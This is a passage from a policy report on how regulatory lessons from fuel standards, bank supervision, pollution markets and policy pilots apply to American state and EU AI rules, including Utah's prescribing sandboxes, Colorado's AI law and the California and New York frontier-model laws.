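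Economists call this leakage, meaning the share of the strict place's gain that is offset elsewhere. Here it is 100 percent, but it would be lower if the federal limit stopped binding. If customers in the other states wanted cars that averaged 4.2 gallons even with no limit, those 60 cars would burn 252 gallons, the national total would fall to 388, and half the saving would remain.

While the federal average binds, a better engine takes the carmaker further below the limit and gives it room to sell still more large cars in the lax states. New technology therefore helps less than advocates of the state limits expected when they argued that the limits would prompt research and so make cars everywhere more efficient.

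Goulder and colleagues put these mechanisms into a simulation of the car market from 2009 to 2020, with seven groups of manufacturers and two groups of states. The strict group, which included two states that were planning to join, covered 41.5 percent of the market. In the first year, extra fuel use by new cars in the other states cancelled about 71 percent of the saving. Another 9 percent was lost because new cars became more expensive and people kept their old ones longer. Over the whole period, leakage was about 70 percent. Each gallon saved cost $7.77, while tightening the federal standard to save the same amount would have cost $4.52 per gallon.

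The cost depended heavily on how many states adopted the strict limits. It would have been $9.67 a gallon if California had acted alone and $2.99 if every state had adopted the same limits.

This forecast could not be checked against actual sales, because in May 2009 the Obama administration agreed to tighten the federal standard and the states agreed to halt their own effort. The forecast also depends on how much the federal standard constrained carmakers. Goulder and colleagues assumed that the standard made an extra mile per gallon worth between $50 and $600 to a carmaker, but they cited other economists' estimates of $8 to $18. When they assumed that the standard put no pressure on carmakers in the first year, leakage over the whole period was still 69 percent, because the standard was due to become much stricter. Leakage fell to 53 percent when the state limits tightened faster.

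In later work, Goulder and the economist Robert Stavins explained that the problem arises when a federal rule caps a national total or lets companies average their performance across states. It usually doesn't arise when the federal rule sets a price on emissions or when companies can't average across states. The theoretical case for a national floor therefore depends partly on how the floor applies. If every car must meet the minimum, a stricter state adds to what the floor achieves, but if only the average must meet it, the stricter state may achieve very little for the country.

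### The same rulebook, applied by two examiners

Regulators can apply the same written rules differently. State-chartered banks in the United States provide an unusually clean test. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns inspecting them every 12 or 18 months, using the same standards to rate each bank's safety and soundness. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) treats this rotation as a natural experiment. Because the schedule determines who examines a bank, regardless of the bank's health, state and federal examiners should on average see banks in the same condition.

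Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by upgrading more often. The gap was widest for the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits. Some of these changes began as a federal visit approached, so the two sets of examiners probably differ more than their ratings do.

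Agarwal and colleagues rejected the view that the arrangement was a sensible division of labour, with a light check one year and a thorough one the next. State examiners undid federal downgrades, which a light check would not explain, and they were most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when careful inspection matters most. Local unemployment was the strongest predictor of leniency, and state agencies with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation, including officials going easy on banks that might later hire them.

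The rotation makes the comparison of ratings convincing, but the evidence on the consequences of leniency is weaker. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay the government aid they had received in the financial crisis. But if unemployment makes examiners lenient, it may also cause banks to fail, and a comparison between states can't fully separate the effects of leniency and unemployment. Agarwal and colleagues also found that a wider gap between the two examiners' ratings of a bank predicted later trouble at that bank.

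The study also bears on arbitrage, since banks' choices about which state to enter or move to were related to how far the state's examiners differed from federal ones. Supervision also became noticeably more lenient when a strict and a lenient regulator began taking turns. Before that, federal and state officials had both supervised a bank in every period.

### When officials tailor a rule to the wrong costs

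Even if nobody moves and everyone enforces evenly, officials still have to work out what each place's rule should be. In *Market-Based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary across Sources*, the economists Meredith Fowlie and Nicholas Muller studied an American market in which companies traded permits to emit nitrogen oxides. A permit covered the same amount of pollution everywhere, although a ton released upwind of a large city does far more harm than a ton released in open country. Fowlie and Muller estimated what would have happened if companies had needed more permits per ton in places where the pollution did more harm.

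With perfect information, tailoring of this kind always raises welfare. But at the costs companies actually faced, it would have lowered welfare compared with the uniform market, because cutting pollution cost more than officials had expected when they set the overall cap.

A small example helps explain how that can happen. Suppose a ton of pollution does 1 unit of harm in one place and 3 in another, and officials expect the cost of cutting pollution in either place to be half the square of the tons cut. A tailored rule that requires a cut of 1 ton in the first place and 3 in the second avoids 10 units of harm at a cost of 5, for a gain of 5. A uniform rule that requires a cut of 2 tons in each place avoids 8 units at a cost of 4, for a gain of 4. Then costs in the second place turn out to be double what officials expected.

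| Rule | Gain if costs are as expected | Gain if costs double in the second place |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: cut 2 tons in each place | 4 | 2 |
| Tailored: cut 1 ton and 3 tons | 5 | 0.5 |
| A charge per ton equal to local harm | 5 | 2.75 |

The tailored rule does worse because it puts the heaviest duty where officials had most underestimated the cost. If costs in the second place had been half the expected level, tailoring's advantage would have been larger than officials expected. The charge does better because companies in the second place respond to the higher cost by cutting 1.5 tons rather than 3. The problem therefore lies in fixing different quantities for different places before anyone knows the costs, rather than in tailoring as such. Fowlie and Muller's result comes from one programme and depends on uncertain estimates of health damage. It is still a useful warning, because the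 theorem in favour of local choice assumes that somebody knows the right level for each place.

### Software served from anywhere, cars tied to streets

How well these findings apply to AI depends mostly on what crosses the border. Gun flows fade with distance because somebody has to carry the gun. A chatbot that runs on a company's servers is equally close to users in every state, so the spillover from a lax state's rules on dangerous models would not fade with distance, and the gun estimates probably understate it. The company can refuse users in particular places, which a gun maker can't do after the sale. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and no state can recall them. For hiring tools, the gun estimates probably overstate the spillover, because most of the harm stays local.

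The county studies apply best to rules that depend on where a company produces something, such as a state law covering only models trained in that state. An AI developer could probably move more easily than a steel mill. But Goulder and colleagues pointed out that carmakers could not escape the state emission limits by moving their factories, because the limits applied where the owner registered the car. Colorado's hiring law is hard to avoid for the same reason. A robotaxi company also has to follow the rules of the cities it serves. It may start in a city with easy permits, but it gives up the passengers in the cities it avoids.

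Most current AI rules apply to each system or each decision, so leakage through averaging is not yet a problem. It could become one if Congress set a national safety standard for robotaxis as an average crash rate across a company's fleet. A strict city could then require more remote supervisors per car, and the company could pay for them by cutting supervision in other cities while its national average stayed the same. The used-car effect is more likely to appear soon. If rules make new hiring software expensive, some employers will keep older tools or go back to reviewing applications by hand, and neither is necessarily fairer to applicants.

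Of these findings, the one about bank examiners probably applies most directly to AI. AI rules rely heavily on judgment, for example about whether a company's risk management is adequate, and the examiners disagreed most on that kind of question. The officials who enforce the EU's AI Act in each country will work from the same text, but with different budgets and local job markets. Uneven enforcement will also be harder to detect than in the bank study, because no two sets of inspectors regularly take turns examining the same AI company.

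Fowlie and Muller's warning applies more strongly to AI than to power plants, whose costs engineers had studied for years. Regulators have few reliable figures on how much more an audit or an explanation requirement costs a small vendor in one state than in another. Because their estimates could be far off, a few broad tiers seem better than many finely adjusted ones, at least until better estimates exist. Where harm is easy to measure and to trace to a company, as in a robotaxi crash, liability can serve much the same purpose as the charge in the table. The company pays more where its cars do more damage, and officials don't have to estimate in advance how much caution each city needs.

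## Pilots and sandboxes: whether one place's trial teaches others

Regulators who don't know what a rule will cost or achieve can try it in one place first. Justice Louis Brandeis made the classic version of this argument in a 1932 US Supreme Court dissent, writing that "a single courageous state may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory". The state would take the risk, and the rest of the country could learn from the result. Unlike Oates's main case for local rules, which depends on places wanting different things, this argument applies even if people everywhere want the same thing, as long as nobody yet knows how to achieve it.

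The argument depends on four conditions. Some state has to run a trial, even though others will benefit from the results without running their own. Somebody has to measure the results well enough to separate the rule's effect from other changes. The results have to hold in other places. Those places have to adopt the rules that worked and avoid the ones that didn't. Colorado abandoned its 2024 AI act before trying it out, and New York City has enforced its bias audit law too weakly for anyone to learn much about what audits achieve.

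### Too few trials, and the wrong ones

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models two places that each choose a policy and then decide whether to pay for a trial of it. A successful trial raises the policy's value by the same amount for any place that uses it. A place whose own trial fails can copy its neighbour's successful policy, but it benefits less the further that policy is from what its residents want.

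In their numerical example, a trial costs 0.25 and has a one in three chance of success. A place on its own would run the trial, because the expected gain of 0.33 exceeds the cost. If its neighbour is already trying the same policy, a second trial helps only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails, so its expected gain is 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.22. That is less than the cost, so the place waits and hopes to copy its neighbour. But the second trial would have been worth 0.22 to each place, or 0.44 in total, so the two places together lose by skipping it.

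A government has less reason to wait for its neighbour's trial when the policy being tested would suit its own residents badly. Each government can therefore push the other to run a trial by testing something more extreme than its own residents want. Callander and Harstad found that both governments do this when their residents' preferences are fairly close, and that the policies they test move further apart as those preferences get closer. For the country as a whole, the best policies to test lie between what the two places' residents want, so that whichever one succeeds will suit both places reasonably well.

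Suppose the two ideals are 0.3 apart and a mismatch costs the square of its distance. The formulas then give the following results.

| After the trials | Gap between the policies tested | Expected gain per place |
|---|---|---|
| Best outcome for the two places together | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Each place picks its own final policy | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| A central government imposes one policy on both | 0.56 | 0.21 |

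In the last row, the central government waits until the trials are over. If only one has succeeded, it imposes that policy. If both have succeeded or both have failed, it picks the policy closer to the national median voter, so each place has an even chance. A place that runs no trial may have to adopt its neighbour's policy even if the neighbour's trial failed. This risk encourages each government to run its own trial, so neither has to distort its policy as much to stop the other from waiting. When the two governments' ideal policies are somewhat further apart, both move their policies towards the middle to make them more likely to be chosen.

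This benefit is fragile, because a place with a successful policy of its own may have to give it up. In the example, imposing one policy does better only if the ideals are less than 0.35 apart, and never if trials are at least as likely to succeed as to fail. With many places, the condition is almost impossible to meet, because local choice always does better once the number of places reaches one divided by the chance of success. With fifty states, a later federal rule would do better only if each state's trial had less than a 2 percent chance of success.

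The model therefore gives little support to the idea that Congress should let states try AI rules and then choose a winner, unless a common rule is valuable in itself. In the version with two places, Callander and Harstad found that harmonising is better if the benefit of having the same policy is large enough. One such benefit is the savings for companies that would otherwise have to follow many rules. They also found a better remedy for free-riding, which is for a place that copies a policy to pay the place that tested it. With the right payment, local choice is as good as the best possible outcome. A federal grant to states whose tested AI rules others adopt would work in much the same way.

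Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, agreed that local governments run too few trials but argued that central governments usually run too many. If the knowledge from a trial is worth 2 to each of three equal districts, and the trial costs its host 3, no district would run it alone, although the country would gain 6 − 3 = 3. A candidate for national office has a reason to run it because they need votes in more than one district. But if the trial costs 7, the country loses 1, and the candidate may still promise it, because two districts are enough to win and the third bears the cost.

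In Cai and Treisman's model, local governments also tend to duplicate one another by all trying the most promising option. Callander and Harstad's model instead produces too much variety. Under either model, fifty states would produce fewer useful lessons than fifty well-planned trials.

A central government can also run local trials itself. Cai and Treisman cite a 2003 survey that counted well over 100 pilots in Britain in the previous five years, in which officials chose sites to provide proper controls or to see how local conditions changed the outcome. Wiseman and Owen (2018), in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, describe a similar American programme. The Department of Agriculture built research stations around the country to test ways of saving topsoil, and varied its methods by region. They consider such federal trials far more rigorous than the patchwork of state policies usually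 called experiments. The value of trials is therefore, by itself, a weak reason to leave AI rules to the states.

### What China's pilots taught its government

Central control doesn't guarantee good trials, though. Since the 1980s, China's ministries have tested policies in selected provinces, cities and counties before deciding whether to extend them nationwide. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) identifies 633 such pilots from 19,812 government documents. About 54 percent of the pilots became national policy.

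The national planning commission tells ministries to choose representative sites, but in 81 percent of the pilots the sites were richer on average than the places that did not take part. In about half of all pilots, the difference was too large to put down to chance. Career incentives explain part of this. Local officials with better prospects of promotion took on more pilots, and those who took part in a successful one were 22 percent more likely to be promoted. Ministries also assigned about 29 percent more pilots to provinces where their minister had previously worked.

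Officials also tried harder during the pilots. Local governments raised spending by about 5 percent in the budget category a pilot covered, but other places did not do the same when the policy became national. Ministries did not fully allow for such extra resources when deciding which policies to extend. Wang and Yang looked at counties that received unexpected income from land sales during a pilot for reasons unrelated to the policy (their terrain and changes in interest rates). A doubling of that income made the policy 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national.

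The policies' effect on local economic growth was 74 percent smaller outside the trial sites than inside them. Richer sites and extra effort probably account for some of the difference. Some of it would have appeared even with perfectly chosen sites, because ministries extend the policies whose pilots looked good, and a few of those pilots looked good only by chance.

One reform let county governments bypass the city governments above them. The first counties to try it were richer than average, and later ones were poorer. Wang and Yang found that the richer counties gained and the poorer ones lost, and that the net effect would have been about zero if every county had adopted it. If the trial had stopped after its first two years, the government would have seen mostly gains. It ultimately did not extend the reform nationwide.

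*Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026) uses a Chinese pilot of crop insurance against natural disasters to illustrate a possible justification for choosing capable places. Able local governments may work out the practical details of a policy, and other places can then use what they learned. If ministries chose sites for this reason, they should have favoured rich ones most for complicated policies, but Wang and Yang found slightly less bias towards rich sites for those policies than for simple ones. Wealth is only a rough measure of administrative skill, so this doesn't settle the matter.

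Copying between Chinese cities also depended on officials' careers, not just on results. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced policies from 2004 to 2020 and found that about 80 percent of new ideas began locally. Other cities' adoption of a policy fell by about 40 percent as soon as the official who created it left office, and cities whose leaders were competing for promotion learned less from each other. Beijing tightened its control after 2013, which overcame some of this rivalry, but the industrial policies it then imposed were 18 to 22 percent less well matched to local industry.

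### Which American states copy which

American states have changed which other states they copy. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied when states adopted 602 policies from the 1950s to the 2010s. For each policy and year, they tested how well different kinds of similarity to the states that already had the policy predicted that another state would adopt it. Until 2000 the best predictor was geographic closeness, which could be because neighbours learn from each other or because they have similar needs.

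Since 2000 the best predictor of whether one state adopts another's policy has been which party controls the state government. In the 2010s, having the same party in full control scored 0.64 on a scale that makes the predictors comparable, while being geographically close scored 0.42. The party effect barely changed when DellaVigna and Kim controlled for voters' policy views, so differences between voters don't explain it. When one party gained full control of a state after 1990, the state became about 2 percentage points more likely to adopt policies that the party favoured, which is a large change because a state that lacks a given policy adopts it in only about 5 percent of years.

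The expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is a clear example. Republican states were slower to join, although the federal government paid at least 90 percent of the cost and a larger share of their residents stood to benefit. When states first joined Medicaid in 1966, their politics did not predict how quickly they joined.

The most worrying result for Brandeis's argument is that, among policies economists had already evaluated, party similarity predicted the spread of effective and ineffective ones alike. This result comes from a much smaller set of policies than the full study, which mostly describes patterns without establishing causes. States may still learn from one another's results, but mainly from states run by the same party. In a simulation based on the patterns of the 1990s, a policy introduced by California spread around the West.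 With the patterns of the 2010s, it spread mostly to politically similar states, and Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it.

### Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Utah now runs the most developed American trials of AI rules. In 2024, its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign an agreement that changes how a rule applies to one company's AI product for a limited, supervised period. The office can do this only with the agency that regulates the field, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its early agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool for diagnosing dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

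In January 2026 the office let Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. In October it let Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. At the same time Utah added pilots for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Physicians check less as each prescribing pilot proceeds. The table's Doctronic details come from a law firm summary, Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, and its Nolla details come from Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

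| Physician's role | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription in advance | First 250 renewals in each class of drug | First 100 patients |
| Reviews each decision afterwards | No such stage | Up to the 500th patient |
| Checks a sample | About 10 percent, chosen at random | Weekly |

These numbers limit what the reviews can establish. If physicians find no serious errors in Nolla's first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be about 3 percent, because at that rate 100 clean cases in a row would happen about one time in twenty. After 500 clean cases, the rate could still be about 0.6 percent. That may be good enough for acne creams, but it would offer little reassurance about a drug that can kill. The reviews also measure whether a physician agrees with the prescription, not whether the patient got better.

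Doctronic's pilot tracks whether patients take their medicine and refill it on time, along with safety, satisfaction, cost and the effect on clinics' work (TechBuzz News, 2026). The findings are to be public. But neither these measures nor the staged reviews include a comparison group. If 85 percent of Doctronic's patients refill on time, officials need to know how many similar patients do so through an ordinary clinic, because people who choose an online service may already be better organised or more comfortable with technology. The state could use pharmacy records to compare them with patients on the same drugs. A better approach would be to offer the service to clinics in a random order and compare those that have it with those still waiting.

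The pilots do better on the first condition. Utah did not wait for other states, probably because it gets local benefits: patients pay only $4 for a Doctronic renewal, and the AI office's official aims include encouraging innovation. The office also aims to protect the public and learn from the results, but its innovation aim gives it some of the same reasons as China's local officials to want its trials to succeed. However, it describes the agreements as a way to gather data before making policy and says they are not endorsements.

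On 20 April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended in a letter that the Doctronic pilot be suspended, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's summary, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's fourteen members had signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which the state sent the next day. Such disagreement is useful in a trial because someone with medical expertise and no stake in the programme's success is looking for problems.

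Geography matters less to whether Utah's results will hold elsewhere than it does in China, since acne responds to the same creams in Ohio. The greater difficulty is that companies choose to apply, know that physicians are checking their work, and can change their software afterwards. A good result for one company's closely watched system in 2026 doesn't show that a rule allowing any company's system to prescribe would be safe. If the recent pattern of copying holds, Republican-run states are the most likely to follow Utah, regardless of the results.

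Harm from a bad prescription falls mostly on the patient, so Brandeis was right that a state can run a trial like Utah's without risk to the rest of the country. He would be wrong about looser testing requirements for powerful AI models, because the harm could spread to other states. Cai and Treisman found that central control reduces trials that harm other states, and that the country is better off without them.

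### The EU's national sandboxes

The AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox in operation, alone or jointly with other countries. The EU has moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027. A company that joins agrees on a plan with the national authority. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority won't fine it for breaching the Act, though the company remains liable for harm to other people.

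A legal duty to open a sandbox addresses governments' reluctance to go first, although they can still open small ones or choose easy cases. The common text also makes lessons easier to transfer. If a Portuguese authority works out how a hiring vendor should document its training data, the answer can also help a Finnish vendor, which faces the same requirement.

EU sandboxes mostly help companies comply with a rule, while Utah uses its agreements to relax a rule and see what happens. A European authority can learn that a duty is unclear or expensive to meet, but not whether a different duty would protect people better, because no country is trying one. The EU's AI Act also doesn't require a comparison group.

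Its provisions on publishing results are also weak. The authority writes a report on each company's time in the sandbox, but the public can read it only if both the company and the authority agree. Even the European Commission needs the company's consent to read it. Each authority must publish a yearly account of lessons and incidents, starting one year after its sandbox opens. A country that opens its sandbox at the new deadline will publish its first account in August 2028, eight months after the duties for hiring tools take effect.

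## State AI laws: what they regulate and how far they differ

Ordinary legislation creates far more variation in American AI rules than planned trials like Utah's do. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws and the bills in Congress that would override those laws are based on the premise that the states have built a confusing patchwork. How large the patchwork looks depends on what counts as an AI law.

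States had one AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, according to figures from earlier work cited in *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, counted 276 laws since the start of 2023, the first year in which legislators were reacting to ChatGPT. Its count is deliberately broad and includes 43 laws classed as state budgets, which may do no more than fund AI research.

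In 2025 state legislators introduced 1,136 bills related to AI and enacted 136 of them, but only 26 of those directly regulated AI companies, according to another Institute for Family Studies brief that drew on the legislative tracker MultiState. The other 81 percent of the enacted laws put no duty on private AI companies. *The State of State AI* (Rice, 2025) counted 210 bills that year that could affect private companies. About one in ten of these concerned employment, and fewer than 3 percent, or roughly six bills, concerned the most powerful models.

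Even the figure of 26 can mislead, because it leaves out duties that fall on AI's customers. A law on when hospitals may use diagnostic software, for example, would put no duty on AI companies, but every hospital would have to understand and follow it.

You can't tell how strict a state is from the number of AI laws it has passed. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports that Texas, Maryland and Georgia passed the most AI laws over five years, 43 in total, while California was not in the top ten. Yet California has some of the most demanding rules for developers. About 40 percent of the legislation set up institutions and procedures rather than regulating conduct.

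### Most bills govern uses

Several groups have sorted state AI bills and laws by subject. Researchers at the University of Florida assigned each 2025 bill to a theme and found 113 on consumer protection, of which 27 concerned housing, and 91 on transparency or labelling. Researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University looked at laws from 2019 to 2024 and found that most regulated particular uses of AI, created study groups or updated education and training. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, used topic modelling, which groups documents by the words that tend to occur together, and found that generative AI and task forces were common themes.

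None of these groupings separates the model layer from the use layer. Truth on the Market's *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, does. It places roughly three-quarters of the bills it examined in the use layer and concludes that a federal law confined to models would leave most state laws standing.

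That figure is a share of bills, with every bill weighted equally. A ban on faked campaign videos counts as much as a law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans. If a quarter of the bills caused three quarters of the legal work, the survey would not show it.

The sponsors also had a stake in the result. The International Center for Law & Economics accepts money from companies, some of which have interests in the subjects it covers, and its finding makes a federal override seem nearly harmless. The Institute for Family Studies has opposed an override, and its finding makes one seem unnecessary. Both arguments are stronger if the patchwork of state laws is small. Still, the two organisations wanted opposite things from Congress and found much the same pattern, and the university researchers' themes are consistent with it.

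The survey's caveat about liability is more important than its headline number. Suppose a state passes a fraud law that makes the developer of an AI model jointly and severally liable, so that a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. If a scammer uses a chatbot to cheat a pensioner out of $50,000 and then disappears, the developer pays the full amount. The law is about fraud, which is a use, but the developer will respond by changing the model, and customers in other states will get the changed version too. Truth on the Market concluded that such a law works as a model-layer rule, whatever its label.

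Colorado's new law avoids this problem by dividing liability for discrimination between the developer and its customer according to fault and forbidding joint liability. Since August 2026, Minnesota has banned AI technology that produces fake nude images, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. One could reasonably classify the ban as a rule about use, but companies that run image generators have to change what the generators produce, at least for people in Minnesota. xAI sued to block the law in July. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a federal court refused to block it in September, mainly because the company had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

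States also copy one another. The ACLU notes that legislators often take text from other bills or from model bills, making small changes that are sometimes significant. As a result, state laws vary less than their number suggests, but the remaining differences are easy to miss because two similar laws can define a key term differently. Preliminary results from the UC Davis researchers suggest that states follow their neighbours on AI. DellaVigna and Kim found that party control had overtaken geography as a predictor of copying in general, but AI laws have so far drawn support from both parties. Illinois's law on powerful models passed almost unanimously, and both Republican and Democratic states have restricted how chatbots interact with children, as ABC News reported in June.

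### Colorado's first law and its replacement

Colorado is the best-documented case of a state that passed a broad AI law and then retreated from it. In May 2024, Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 despite publicly stated reservations. The law covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. It required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats people according to traits such as race or sex.

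Colorado's AI law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session and again in a special session that Polis called partly for this purpose, so they postponed the law to 30 June 2026. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that Trump's executive order singled out the law for criticism and that Polis himself had supported a federal ban on state AI regulation.

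xAI sued on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department filed its own complaint on 24 April, which Levi and Ghaemmaghami, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, describe as the first time the federal government had joined a case against a state AI law. There were two main constitutional arguments. One was that the disclosure duties forced companies to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. The other was that the duty to prevent discrimination was itself discriminatory. The Justice Department argued that a company could not prevent unintended gaps between groups without treating people differently by race and sex, and it objected that the law exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

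No court has ruled on either argument. On 27 April, a magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement that both sides had requested. Four days later legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Levi and Ghaemmaghami think the change was probably a response to pressure from Washington and the industry. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* traces the bill to recommendations from a working group that Polis had convened the previous autumn, months before the lawsuit. The two accounts are compatible, since the lawsuit probably sped up a retreat that had already begun.

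| Duty | 2024 law (never in force) | 2026 law (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and users | No separate duty; ordinary discrimination law applies |
| Checking for risks | Risk management programme and yearly impact assessments | None |
| Documents from the developer | Uses, training data and limits, plus evaluation methods, data governance and discrimination risks | Uses, categories of training data, limits and instructions for human review |
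| Reports to the attorney general | Required | None |
| Notice beforehand | Before covered decisions, and whenever a consumer deals with an AI system | Before covered decisions only |
| After a bad outcome | Principal reasons, the AI's degree of contribution and data sources | Plain-language description within 30 days |
| Correcting data and asking for human review | Yes, with review where technically feasible | Yes, with review where commercially reasonable |

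The 2024 law already had a version of human review, as McDermott notes, though Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe it as a new right. The main change is that the new law drops every duty that would have made a company find out whether its tool discriminates. An employer could reject women at twice the rate of men, explain each rejection promptly and clearly, and fully comply. A rejected woman could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, but she would have to discover the pattern herself, which is hard to do from individual explanations.

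The new law also varies by use within the state. It largely exempts hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, and it treats insurers as compliant if they follow Colorado's separate insurance rules on algorithms, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. EPIC criticised these exemptions because they cover many of the organisations most likely to use such tools. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so individuals can't sue under it. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to fix a problem before facing enforcement.

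### The law takes effect before anyone can enforce it

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules before 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) covered both this law and a new one on chatbot safety that takes effect on the same day. The department published a first draft in August and a revision on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. Much of the dispute concerns how large a part a tool must play in a decision before the law applies. Crenshaw also asked that no duty start until at least a year after the rules are final. The attorney general had said only that he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, which doesn't bind him later.

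The court's order gives companies firmer protection. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), the attorney general may not start even an investigation under the 2024 law, or under any replacement passed in the same session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to make that request. (Davis Wright Tremaine put the deadline at 11 June, but the order ties it to the rules.)

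If the attorney general adopted the rules on 31 December 2026, xAI could wait until 28 January 2027 to file, and the judge would need time to decide. A Denver employer that sent no notices in January would have broken the law, but the attorney general could not pursue it for violations that month. Colorado's rules therefore have a known effective date, but it is unknown when they will begin to affect employers.

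Colorado's replacement law removes most of what the equal protection argument attacked, but it remains open to the compelled speech argument because it consists mostly of disclosures that companies must make. McDermott expects both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge it. A ruling for them could affect the many other states that have settled on disclosure. Rice found that legislators in 2025 moved away from sweeping frameworks and towards narrower laws centred on transparency, and Connecticut did the same in June 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Connecticut's new law makes employers say in official layoff notices whether AI contributed to the job losses, and from October 2027 it will require more detailed disclosure about automated hiring tools.

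California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law and cover some of the same ground, but they apply to a narrower range of organizations. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, California covers only businesses above certain thresholds, such as yearly revenue of roughly $28 million or the personal data of 100,000 people or households. Colorado has no minimum size and includes nonprofits, so a charity with twenty staff has duties in Denver that it wouldn't have in Sacramento. California requires more of the businesses it covers, which must generally let people either opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. It makes an exception for some hiring tools that only assess whether applicants can do the job and don't discriminate unlawfully.

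### The frontier-developer laws are mostly alike

The economic case for uniform rules is strongest for rules on AI models themselves, where state laws already differ least. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Both regulate frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems, and address catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

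| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers, with the same $500 million line |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | A safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
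| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Outside evaluation | Optional; the developer must disclose whether it used any | Optional; the developer must disclose whether it used any |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Not in this law |

A developer that discovers a covered incident on a Monday may therefore have to tell New York by Thursday and California by the Tuesday two weeks later. Filing two reports is a nuisance, but the laws don't conflict, because the developer can send both reports by the earlier deadline. One safety framework can also serve both states.

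Illinois's law follows the same outline but also requires developers to hire an independent auditor to review whether they are following their own safety policies. But a company whose policy promises very little can easily pass such an audit.

CSIS compared these laws with bills in other states, the EU's code of practice and voluntary industry commitments. Four duties appeared in all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing at least part of it, assessing risks and reducing them. The American laws set similar, very high thresholds for catastrophe, typically more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A $200 million theft carried out with a model's help would fall well below the damage threshold. The EU covers more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

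The states converged partly by dropping the provisions that met the strongest opposition. In 2024 California's legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. None of the newer state bills has a shutdown requirement. Earlier versions of RAISE and SB 53 required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement from both. CSIS observes that the remaining requirements resemble what the leading companies were already doing. The similarity of the laws is good evidence that a developer can comply with all of them, but much weaker evidence that the shared duties are strict enough. Each state had a reason to give too little weight to harm beyond its borders, so similar laws can all be too weak in the same way.

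The agreement may also be temporary. According to Mills, California enacted a law in 2026 under which the state will certify independent organisations to verify AI companies' safety claims. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger safety requirements, which may include outside evaluators and the reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. Illinois's law makes outside evaluation compulsory, and Michigan's pending bill would do the same. If those states wrote different standards for evaluators, a developer could need several evaluations of the same model. That would cost far more than meeting two reporting deadlines, and it would be the strongest case for one national testing body.

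### Texas forbids bad intentions

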